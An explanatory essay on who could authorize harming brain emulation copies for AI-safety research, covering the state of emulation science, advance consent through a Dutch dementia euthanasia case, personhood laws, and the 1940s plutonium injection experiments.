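# Who may authorize harming brain emulations to avert an AI catastrophe

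## What an emulation is and what would need authorizing

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to reproduce how it works. Researchers have made early models of this kind for worms and fruit flies, but nobody has made one of a human. Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) hope that human emulations could one day help prevent an AI catastrophe, a disaster on the scale of mass death or human extinction caused by people misusing AI systems or losing control of them. Building and altering emulations might itself do harm if emulations can suffer, which raises the question of who, if anyone, could have the authority to approve that harm.

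The candidates for authorizing harm to an emulation include the person whose brain a laboratory scanned (the source person), the laboratory, an ethics board, the public, a national government and an international body. None of them has ruled on a human emulation. Several have had to decide whether to expose patients, soldiers, children or apes to harm for a larger purpose, and those decisions are the closest available guide.

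### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording, mapping and modelling. Recording comes first because it needs a living brain. Researchers insert electrodes, or make nerve cells (neurons) glow when active and film them, to learn how each cell responds to its inputs. To map the brain after death, technicians fix it with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished wiring map is called a connectome. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and run the model, ideally joined to a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

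Present methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so a source person would be dead before any emulation of them ran. The mapping produces a file, and whoever holds it can start one running instance (a copy) or many from the same scan.

The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues uses "emulation" for models that match a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a language model trained on somebody's diary a simulation. Such a model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it was missing, because it reproduces the processes that generate the person's words.

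### How far the work has come

Researchers have made faster progress in mapping the wiring of brains than in recording their activity. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The closest results that Zanichelli and colleagues found cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only some 300. Complete wiring maps exist for the worm and for the adult fruit fly, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work.

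The fly drew wide public attention in September 2026, after Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of an adult male's central nervous system. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) puts the map at over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days, programmers had connected simulations based on it to video games. In a version of the shooting game Doom, the simulation sent an electrical pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal each time the player took damage. Some onlookers were uneasy, and at least one suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly.

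Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a guide to what these demonstrations do, that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the whole loop from sensation to movement, and according to its creator, the one named in his title had learned a single music track and failed on others. The map itself gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest published fly model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, fills the gap by giving every neuron identical properties and setting the strength of the link between two neurons to *g* × *A*. Here *A* is the number of connections between them in the map (positive if they excite the receiving cell, negative if they inhibit it),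 and *g* is one constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error.

Although crude, models of this type predict how the fly's feeding and grooming circuits respond. It is less clear whether they count as emulations. According to the survey's summary website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a minimal emulation must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, include different types of cell and run at the speed at which neurons fire. A model with identical neurons has difficulty meeting the requirement for different cell types. This bears on the boldest claim so far, by the company Eon Systems, that it has joined an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon published code for the brain model, which is based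 on the 2024 work, but did not release the connection to the body, which was the new part. Shiu, who also co-authored the survey, holds equity in Eon.

Eon says it will emulate a mouse, with 70 million neurons, within two years. The largest dense map of mouse brain so far covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain could take up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the survey's co-authors, now describes a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million, using better microscopy and automated tracing. Even on that hopeful estimate, the map alone would take longer than Eon allows for the whole emulation.

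Work on human brains is much further behind. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and reviewers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The Asimov Press essayist expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". In November 2026 Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging does not pick out single neurons, so on the survey's definitions the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

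Most brain models hold the strength of their connections fixed, so they cannot learn or form lasting memories. This gap matters especially for the request set out below, because a copy that lived through a month would need a model of how those strengths change, and nobody yet has a good one for a human brain.

### Emulation as a route to safer AI

The central difficulty with advanced AI is alignment, getting a system to pursue aims that people would endorse. Brain emulation might help because an emulation of a decent person would already have human values. Zanichelli and colleagues list the prospect of AI "whose native architecture mirrors our own" among the motives for the field. If a laboratory could run many copies of a trusted person, perhaps faster than real time, the copies could do safety research or supervise other AI systems at closer to those systems' speed. Researchers could also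 study things in an emulation that they cannot study in a living brain, such as how values form and what makes them break down. The Asimov Press essayist took up the subject for reasons like these, but writes that he is now less sure of them, given how fast AI is moving.

Critics answer that the attempt would probably make matters worse. Researchers would learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence long before anyone had a faithful human emulation, and AI developers could use those partial results to build powerful systems without human motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a version of this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). Emulation projects may also use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, and the more they do so, the less reason there is to trust the emulation to behave like a person. If powerful AI arrives within a decade or two, human emulations may also come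 too late to help. Much depends on whether partial results would leak and whether a well-funded project could move quickly enough to matter. An authorizer would have to weigh a laboratory's claim that its work is needed to avert a catastrophe while those questions are still disputed.

### Why an emulation could be a victim

Anders Sandberg, who wrote an early roadmap for the field with Bostrom in 2008, set out the moral problem in his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*. If consciousness depends on what the parts of a brain do and how they affect one another, a model that reproduces all of that should also be conscious and able to feel pain and fear. Not everyone accepts this premise. John Searle argued for decades that simulating a mind doesn't give a computer a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make it wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness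 to a system's physical causal structure, hold that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even while running a perfect brain model.

Sandberg left this question open and proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. They would owe an emulated mouse the same care as a living one. Under this rule, researchers might give up useful experiments to protect a program that feels nothing. Mistreating a program that does feel could be a far larger mistake, because the same program can be run a thousand times.

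The problem is more serious because whoever runs an emulation can copy, edit, pause and erase it.

- Copying produces new subjects, each of whom would remember being the source person and would have had no say in being started.
- Editing can reach memory, mood and preference, including the preference to be left alone.
- Pausing may hurt nobody who is paused, who would notice no gap, but it lets the operator decide whether they ever see another day.
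- Erasing looks like killing. If the operator keeps a saved version, it may look more like taking away every memory since the save.

An emulation's distress might show only in data that the operator alone can read, whereas a prisoner or a laboratory animal can struggle, and other people can see the injuries.

### Justification, authority and excuse

A proposal to harm copies raises three questions that people tend to confuse. The first is justification, or whether the reasons for causing the harm outweigh the reasons against it. The second is authority, or who has the standing to make a decision that others should accept even if it turns out to be a poor one. The third is excuse, or whether others should blame someone who went ahead without approval.

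Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture company correctly works out that $50,000 lying idle in the company's account would save several lives if a malaria charity had it. She has a good reason to send the money, but doing so would still be stealing, because only the directors may give it away. The directors could spend the same sum on a golf sponsorship that brings in no customers, which would be a bad decision but one they are entitled to make. If a robber held a gun to the bookkeeper's head and she sent him the money, the transfer would be unauthorized and do no good, yet hardly anyone would blame her.

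A catastrophe can reasonably change our view of acting without authority. If the $50,000 would stop a plague tomorrow and no director could be found, most people would want the bookkeeper to send it. Many legal systems allow for such cases through the necessity defence, a plea made after the act that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. But the defence covers one past act and does not give her the power to sign next month's transfers. A laboratory that asks for permission beforehand wants something closer to that power, and an authorizer, the person or body that approves the harm in advance, needs some standing to grant it.

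One well-known theory does derive authority from good judgment. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first's directions than by relying on their own judgment. A laboratory could appeal to this theory, since it presumably knows more about AI risk than a volunteer does. But that knowledge only supports trusting its estimate of the risk. The laboratory has no special skill in judging whether a particular mind ought to spend a month in distress for everyone else's sake, and it may stand to gain if the answer is yes. Raz later allowed that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

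### Consent and the right to stop

The usual way to authorize harm in research is to ask the person who will bear it. The classic statement of this rule is the Nuremberg Code, ten points that American judges set out in 1947 in their judgment on German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first point begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Under the Code, subjects must have the legal capacity to consent, be free of force and deceit, and know enough about the nature, purpose and hazards of the experiment to make a sound decision. The ninth point says that subjects must be free to end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which going on seems impossible. Later research rules built on these requirements, which together are now called informed consent.

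Emulation complicates each part of this. The source person may have consented, but the copies are the ones who would suffer. A copy would wake with a memory of signing the consent form, and it is hard to say whether that memory amounts to its own consent. The laboratory could ask each copy for consent after start-up, but by then it would already have created the subject. Withdrawal is harder still because a copy, unlike a human volunteer, can leave only if the laboratory has built a way out, and someone would then have to decide whether leaving means a pause, deletion or a life somewhere else. An edit might also weaken the wish to stop without easing the distress, in which case the laboratory could not infer anything from the copy's silence.

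### What the law leaves out

Research law would be the natural safeguard, but it was written for people with bodies. In the United States, the main protection is the Common Rule, which governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines a human subject as a "living individual" about whom an investigator obtains information or samples in certain ways. Nobody has tested whether a running emulation is a living individual, but on an ordinary reading it is not, and neither is a dead source person. A living source person might qualify, because the definition also covers people about whom researchers generate identifiable private information, and a working model of someone's brain would surely be that. An ethics board would then have to protect the source person, but it would treat the copies as data.

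European animal law has a similar limit. Directive 2010/63/EU, which regulates experiments on animals, covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods such as octopuses. It doesn't cover an emulated mouse, which is a file rather than a live animal. An emulated human is excluded for the same reason, and also because the directive covers only non-human animals.

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Four states have enacted such bills.

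| State | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022; also covers animals, objects and the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | Law in force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending as of June 2026 |
| Kentucky | A legislator announced a bill in September 2026 |

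Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) gives the dates for North Dakota, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) gives those for the pending bills. The news from Kentucky comes from James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

These laws are worded broadly enough that they could cover emulations, though they were not written with emulations in mind. The early ones grew out of opposition to rights for rivers and animals, and AI Frontiers describes AI as almost an afterthought in them. Sponsors of the newer bills mostly want to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood in artificial intelligence, as well as in inanimate objects, plants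 and weather. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights of an individual as well as those of bodies such as companies. Tennessee's law, as the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) summarizes it, excludes any "software program" from the word "person", and an emulation is plainly a software program. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI nonsentient and defines it as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", a definition that a faithful copy of a human brain would fit better than any chatbot does.

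These laws have little practical effect today because AI systems have no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that they mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise extend personhood case by case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending. None of the laws or bills The Regulatory Review counted had an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. Denying personhood does not in itself permit cruelty. Animals have legal protection without being persons, and a legislature could protect copies in the same way, though as far as is known none has tried. So a copy in Tennessee could not go to court as a person, and no research law would clearly require a laboratory there to ask anyone's permission.

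### The test request

The same invented application, the test request, will go to each candidate authorizer in turn. A laboratory asks to do the following:

- start 1,000 copies of one volunteer from a single scan;
- run each copy for a subjective month, which means a month as the copy experiences it, however long the computer takes;
- make edits to the copies that it expects to cause severe distress in 100 of them.

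Its reason is that it believes the result would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The numbers in the request are invented. No laboratory has made such an application, and none could carry out the work now. According to the survey's website, one human-scale model running in real time needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion calculations a second, and the request calls for a thousand of them. A thousand subjective months come to about 83 years of experience. If the distress lasts the whole month in each of the 100 copies, which all remember being the same person, it adds up to a little over eight years.

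An authorizer would need to ask the laboratory several questions it has not answered. How far would the risk fall, and how does the laboratory know? Could a copy in distress stop? What will happen to the 1,000 copies when the month is over?

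## The source person: advance consent and a Dutch dementia ruling

The source person seems the obvious one to ask about the test request, because the laboratory would scan their brain. The law lets people decide some things for a later self who will be unable to decide. A patient can refuse a ventilator years before she needs one. In the Netherlands she can also ask in writing for a doctor to end her life if dementia leaves her unable to ask in person. This is advance consent, agreement given now to the treatment of a later self, or of a copy, whom nobody may ask again. If people can bind a later self changed that much by dementia, perhaps a source person can bind a copy. An April 2020 ruling by the Dutch Supreme Court shows how far this power goes.

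### A request written four years early

Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the woman in the case Mrs. Cornel, a pseudonym. She learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. She wrote a request for euthanasia, and both her family doctor and her geriatrician were confident that she was competent to make it. She wrote that she wanted to die when she was "still passably conscious and no longer able to remain at home with my husband". She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request "about which I might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious".

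In January 2015 she changed the wording. In the translation by Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, the new opening expressed a wish for euthanasia "when I think the time is right". The last line expressed her trust that "at my request euthanasia will be performed". In between she repeated, "I do not want to be placed in a nursing home". Someone could read the new wording as an instruction to act once she entered a home, or as a plan to ask in person, which she then became too ill to carry out. Wijsbek and Nys attribute the change to her geriatrician, who had told her that the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm a request before a doctor acted on it.

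Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. At night she roamed the corridors, banging on doors in search of her husband. She cried a great deal, hit and bit the staff, and told them about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Marinou Arends, the home's geriatrician, asked whether to help her die, Mrs. Cornel answered that this would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes. After a month of observation, Arends consulted the family, the care team and two independent doctors, who all agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her situation met the conditions she had written down.

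In April Arends put a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen, and later injected a second dose. Mrs. Cornel pulled back when Arends inserted the drip, and tried to sit up as the lethal procedure began. Her family held her while Arends gave the rest of the drug. Arends first reported physical resistance but later said it could just as well have been a shock reaction. An anaesthetist supported her view that it was a reflex. According to *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022), Arends also said she would have gone ahead even if Mrs. Cornel had said no, because dementia had made such statements meaningless.

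### Five rulings on one document

Ending a life on request is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor meets six requirements. The two most important are that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. An act in force since 2002 lets a written request replace a spoken one when patients can no longer express their will. The other requirements then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), but the legislators did not specify those changes.

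A regional committee that reviews reported cases decided that Arends had broken the rules. It found that the request could be read in two ways and held that a doctor should be cautious about an irreversible act. It also criticized her for hiding the sedative and for continuing after Mrs. Cornel moved. Two disciplinary boards agreed that the request was too unclear. The lower board reprimanded Arends and insisted that people with dementia keep the right to refuse euthanasia. The appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning because she had investigated thoroughly.

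Prosecutors then charged the doctor with ending a life on request or, alternatively, with murder, though they asked for no punishment. In September 2019 the District Court of The Hague ruled that she had met all the requirements. The judges reasoned that if Mrs. Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment, her document would have just announced a later request and been useless once she was too ill to make one. They also found that the doctor had no duty to ask her again, since she could not have understood the question.

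On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that decision and set conditions for later cases:

- The patient must have asked specifically for death in a situation where advanced dementia prevents them from expressing their will. The doctor may look beyond the wording to other evidence of what the patient meant.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.
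- Euthanasia may be ruled out if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition differs from the one they described.
- The doctor should consult two independent doctors beforehand, and may sedate a patient who might react unpredictably.

The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport en Justitie en Veiligheid* (2020), a letter from two ministers to the lower house of parliament explaining the ruling, says that the suffering must be present when the doctor acts, so a written prediction of it is not enough. An objection from a patient without capacity does not withdraw the request, but it may show that the patient is not suffering unbearably or is not in the situation they had in mind. A doctor may always decline. The Court also set aside the disciplinary warning, but the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for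 euthanasia* (2020) explains that it ruled "in the interest of the law", a procedure that guides later cases without changing the outcome for the parties.

Buijsen thinks the Court skipped the hardest question, since its judgments do not mention fundamental rights. European human rights law requires a state that allows euthanasia to protect people who cannot decide freely and with full understanding. Doctors remain wary, and before the trial 220 of them placed a newspaper advertisement saying they would never perform euthanasia on a patient who was unaware of it. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022 doctors performed euthanasia on six people with advanced dementia based on a written request, and on 282 people with dementia who could still ask for themselves.

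### Dworkin and Dresser

The ruling settles what a Dutch doctor may do, but it doesn't explain why a person's earlier wishes should still govern once he can no longer understand them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) pointed out that we can consider a person with dementia as he is now, or consider his whole life, with dementia as only its last stage. The two views can lead to different conclusions about his interests.

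In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant rather than unpleasant experiences, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is good by one's own standards. Someone who nurses a dying friend for months gives up many pleasant evenings for something that matters more to her. Dworkin held that critical interests survive the loss of the ability to think about them and take priority when the two conflict.

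Dworkin's hardest example was Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student remembered as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He concluded that doctors should respect it even though she was enjoying her life, because overruling it for her own good would be paternalistic.

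The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995) replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* that others should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Her reasons include that many people with dementia do not suffer and adjust well to their new circumstances, which a critic of hers calls undeniable in The Hastings Center's *Avoiding Dementia, Causing Moral Distress*. A healthy person may therefore sign a directive out of fear of a life that would turn out to be bearable. Dresser (2018) concludes in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that the shortcomings of deciding in advance, together with society's duties to people with disabilities, justify limiting what a directive can control.

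Defenders of directives answer that a patient with severe dementia has not changed her mind, because she can no longer weigh one kind of life against another. Wijsbek and Nys quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who contrasts her with Saul in the Bible. Saul revoked his old values when he converted, whereas the values of someone with dementia have "only disappeared beyond the horizon". On this view, a later self can overrule an earlier one only by thinking the matter through again.

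Dutch law combines the two positions. A patient's earlier request can replace a present one, as Dworkin would want, but only while the patient is suffering, so a contented Margo could not receive euthanasia whatever she had signed. Asscher and van de Vathorst think doctors would be morally right to follow the directive even if the patient were content, but they describe the law as requiring that the patient's earlier and current interests agree. Mrs. Cornel's did, which made her case easier than Margo's.

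### From one later self to a thousand copies

In one respect, a source person has a better claim to decide for a copy than Mrs. Cornel had to decide for her later self. By the end she could not recognize herself in a mirror, whereas a faithful copy would wake with the source person's memories, values and opinions, and would probably still find the reasons for signing the consent convincing.

Derek Parfit held in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the important link between a person now and a person later is psychological. By that test, the copy is closely linked to the source person, but Mrs. Cornel in the nursing home was barely linked to the woman who wrote the request. Wijsbek and Nys argue instead that a human being remains the same individual as long as the same living organism survives. That view supports the authority of Mrs. Cornel's request but not the source person's authority over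 the copy, which is a different organism. So anyone who relies on the Dutch ruling to defend the source person's authority has to explain why the body matters in one case and the mind in the other.

Even if a psychological link is enough, the source person would not live through the month of distress they had agreed to, whether the scan killed them, as present methods would, or a gentler scanner let them go home the same evening. Mrs. Cornel, by contrast, was deciding about a future that she expected to be her own, and she would have borne the consequences of a mistake herself. The copy would also begin to diverge from the source person at once, because its experiences would be different. If the source person changed their mind a week later, the copy would not know, and if the copy changed its mind, it could not revoke the source person's signed consent.

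Making many copies adds a further difficulty, because one person cannot be identical with a thousand different people, and the copies would clearly be different people once they had different thoughts. Parfit would reply that identity is not what matters, and that a source person could have reason to care about each copy much as they care about their own future. But caring about someone does not give you the right to volunteer them. Parfit also believed that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, so even if a copy counts as a future self, his theory gives the source person little freedom to sign away a month of the copy's life.

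Volunteers in drug trials accept one in ten risks, but they are also the people who may fall ill. In the test request, the laboratory expects 100 copies to suffer, and none of them would be the living person who accepted the odds. It is therefore misleading for a source person to think of the scan as a lottery with a one in ten chance of waking up in distress.

The Dutch conditions are a bigger obstacle to relying on the source person's advance consent than the puzzles about identity are. According to the Tweede Kamer letter, a written request can replace a present one only when the doctor is convinced that the patient can no longer form and express a will. Until then it can only support or clarify what the patient is asking for now. A newly started copy could form and express a will, so its answer would replace the source person's written consent. Dworkin's theory leads to the same conclusion,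 because he gave a directive authority only if its author had not revoked it while competent. He and Dresser disagree about Margo, but neither has grounds for overriding a competent copy's refusal.

The laboratory might argue that the form would apply if its edits destroyed a copy's capacity to decide. But the laboratory would have caused that incapacity, whereas Mrs. Cornel's doctors did not cause her dementia. Unbearable suffering gives a Dutch doctor a reason to act because the act will end it, while the laboratory would be causing suffering to benefit other people. A source person who would gladly give their life to avert a catastrophe has a critical interest in helping, and Dworkin's theory would count that interest. Dresser would answer that the copy's distress also counts, whatever the source person valued when signing.

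The source person's foresight also deserves less trust. Mrs. Cornel had watched her mother's illness for twelve years, and Wijsbek and Nys use this to argue that she knew what she was asking to avoid. Nobody has watched a copy live through an edit of this kind, so the source person would be guessing.

### What the source person can refuse

The source person cannot give away a copy's month, but may still be able to prevent it. Wijsbek and Nys distinguish refusing treatment from asking for death. Treating a patient against her will violates her autonomy, but declining to kill her does not, because nobody has a right to have a doctor end their life. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should need the source person's permission to make or run the scan, but should not treat that permission as covering everything it might do to the copies.

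Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, propose something similar for AI models that predict or imitate a living person. They want permission for such models to be revocable and given for a stated purpose, and they argue that neither the person nor the company should own the model outright. Their proposal sets aside whether the model is sentient, so it would protect the source person but not the copy. It would also do little for a source person who died in the scan and so could not revoke permission.

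In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), written in the style of an encyclopedia article, a source person loses this control. Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate, lets a laboratory scan his brain. Others share the file and experiment on it without his permission, the courts rule that he has no right to control its use, and people go on running copies of him for work. The copies are popular partly because they start up cheerful and eager to help. Acevedo was an enthusiastic volunteer when he was scanned, and each copy wakes in that mood, unaware of what has happened to the others. The story shows why a copy's willingness in its first minutes should not count for much until someone has told it what it is being asked to join, though it isn't evidence of what courts would do.

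### Whether a copy can agree for itself

A laboratory could start a copy and ask for its consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, doubt this would solve the problem. They discuss Emma, an imagined emulation that a company assembles from the scans of thousands of people and trains to be safe. Emma's consent would be a product of her training, so she could not have given it beforehand. Safety testing may also require the company to deceive her, for example about whether she is still being tested, and consent based on deception is not informed. Even honest consent would need unusually strong evidence, because the harm is severe and mainly benefits others. Bradley and Saad compare this to donating a kidney to a stranger, which calls for much better evidence of consent than a routine operation does. Emma's mind also changes so much during training that her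 agreement at one stage doesn't show that she still agrees at the next.

The first of these objections is weaker against the test request. A copy of one volunteer would wake with values that the source person had formed over an ordinary life, not values chosen by the laboratory, so its first answer could be its own. But once the laboratory begins to edit the copy, the edits may make it agree. Bradley and Saad discuss an extreme example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, a conscious probe built to take joy in flying into the sun for science. They think creating such a being is morally dubious, partly because it may have no chance to reflect on its values and change them. If a copy became content to suffer only after an edit, the laboratory should give more weight to what it wanted before.

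The laboratory might need to deceive the copies, depending on what it is trying to learn. If it wants to know whether a person's values hold up under distress, a copy that knows it is in an experiment may pretend to cope better than it does. Human research sometimes allows mild deception if researchers explain it afterwards. However, the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to deceive participants about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. By that standard, the laboratory could not both deceive the copies and cause them severe distress.

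Suppose the laboratory deceives nobody. It starts a copy and tells it the date, what it is, how many other copies there will be, what the edits are likely to do, and how good the evidence is that the work would lower the risk of a catastrophe. The copy can take its time, get advice from someone outside the laboratory, and stop whenever it likes. If it agrees, it is hard to think of anyone whose permission would be better. The lottery also makes sense here, because a copy that doesn't yet know whether it will be among the 100 is accepting a one in ten risk that it will itself bear.

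Such a copy could speak only for itself. A thousand copies just started from the same scan would probably give much the same answer to the same question, so their agreement would not amount to a thousand independent judgments. The laboratory could also start a copy, erase it if it refused, and try different wordings on fresh copies until one agreed. An authorizer would therefore need a record of every copy the laboratory had started, including those that refused.

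A copy also has to be able to refuse safely. If refusing means being erased, or paused with no guarantee of being restarted, a copy that agrees does so under threat. The laboratory would have to promise in advance to keep refusers running in conditions they could accept. Keeping that promise to a thousand copies would be expensive and have no obvious end date, which might be a good reason to start far fewer.

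An edit might leave a copy unable to ask for a stop, so the copy could leave instructions beforehand about when the laboratory must end the month. This would also be advance consent, but it would come from the same running copy a few days earlier, which is much closer to the edited copy than the source person is. Mrs. Cornel appointed her husband and daughter to press for her wishes when she no longer could. A copy could similarly appoint an unedited copy from the same scan, which would know its values better than any relative would, and give it the power to end the month.

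The Dutch ruling offers a useful minimum for such cases. Under it, the words and behaviour of a patient without capacity can stop a doctor from acting, even though they don't formally withdraw the request. Likewise, a laboratory should treat an edited copy's pleas as a reason to stop, rather than dismiss them as a side effect of the edit. Arends was ready to go ahead over a spoken no, and that attitude would be dangerous in laboratory staff who could read and change the objecting mind. The laboratory would reply that stopping might leave the world unprotected against a catastrophe. That could be a strong argument to put to the copy, but a copy that refused would still not have consented.

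The laboratory's test request includes none of these protections for the copies. A better version would start a single copy, ask whether it agrees to the test, and accept its answer. That copy would still have had no say in being started, but the source person shares its values and can judge better than anyone else whether they would want to wake up to that question.

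## The research institution: plutonium injections and a fictional emulation company

The laboratory in the test request might argue that it needs no outside permission because it understands the experiment best, knows what danger it hopes to avert, and is the one people would blame if the catastrophe came. Doctors in the American atomic bomb programme were in a similar position in 1945, when they began injecting hospital patients with plutonium. Fifty years later a presidential panel, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), published its final report on who had made that decision, what the patients had known and why the government had hidden it.

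### Eighteen patients

In August 1944 a glass vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory designing the atomic bomb. The vial held the laboratory's entire supply of plutonium, and he swallowed some of it. Louis Hempelmann, the health director, pumped Mastick's stomach but could not tell how much remained in his body. Hundreds of workers would soon be mass-producing plutonium, and doctors remembered the workers who had licked their brushes while painting watch dials with radium. Many had developed bone disease, and some had developed cancer.

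Hempelmann asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, to authorize research on detecting plutonium in the body. Oppenheimer agreed, but wrote that he would prefer any biological studies to be done elsewhere. Nine days later Hempelmann met Colonel Stafford Warren, medical director of the Manhattan Project, the wartime organization that built the bomb, and they agreed on experiments with both animals and people. In March 1945 urine tests suggested that some Los Alamos workers might be carrying at least a microgram (a millionth of a gram) of plutonium, the amount the project soon adopted as its working limit. Because the calculation relied on animal data, Hempelmann proposed injecting a hospital patient with a known dose and measuring how much came out in urine and faeces. Oppenheimer sent the proposal with his "personal endorsement" to Warren, who, like Oppenheimer and Hempelmann,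 worked for the bomb project.

Doctors injected eighteen patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, looked for evidence that the patients had agreed. Sixteen of the medical charts survived, and fifteen contained no record of consent. ACHRE pieced together the rest from letters and interviews.

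| Hospital | Patients | What the evidence suggests they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1 | He did not consent, according to a doctor who said he gave the injection |
| University of Chicago | 3 | Doctors said the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others |
| University of California | 3 | Doctors compared it to substances that control growth; some patients may have known nothing |
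| University of Rochester | 11 | They did not know they were in an experiment that could not help them |

The Chicago wording was misleading, because it implied that the patients had some chance of benefiting and they had none.

The doctors expected no immediate illness from such small doses, and apparently nobody fell ill. They worried about cancer in ten or twenty years, and tried to avoid it by choosing patients they expected to die sooner. At Chicago, which used the highest doses, all three patients were apparently terminally ill. But the patient at Oak Ridge, Ebb Cade, was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, and some of the others lived much longer than a doctor might have guessed. ACHRE notes that a Rochester patient with Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, lived until 1984. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone.

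Rochester doctors also injected six patients with uranium. The experiment's endpoint was the smallest damage they could detect, which they reported in the sixth patient. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the test request, because in both cases the researchers plan to cause harm.

### Who gained

The research was useful. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, used the results to build a model that estimates how much plutonium remains in a person's body based on how much they excrete. Nuclear plants almost everywhere have used the model, with some changes, since 1950. It protects workers in the industry that ran the experiment, which gave the patients no medical benefit.

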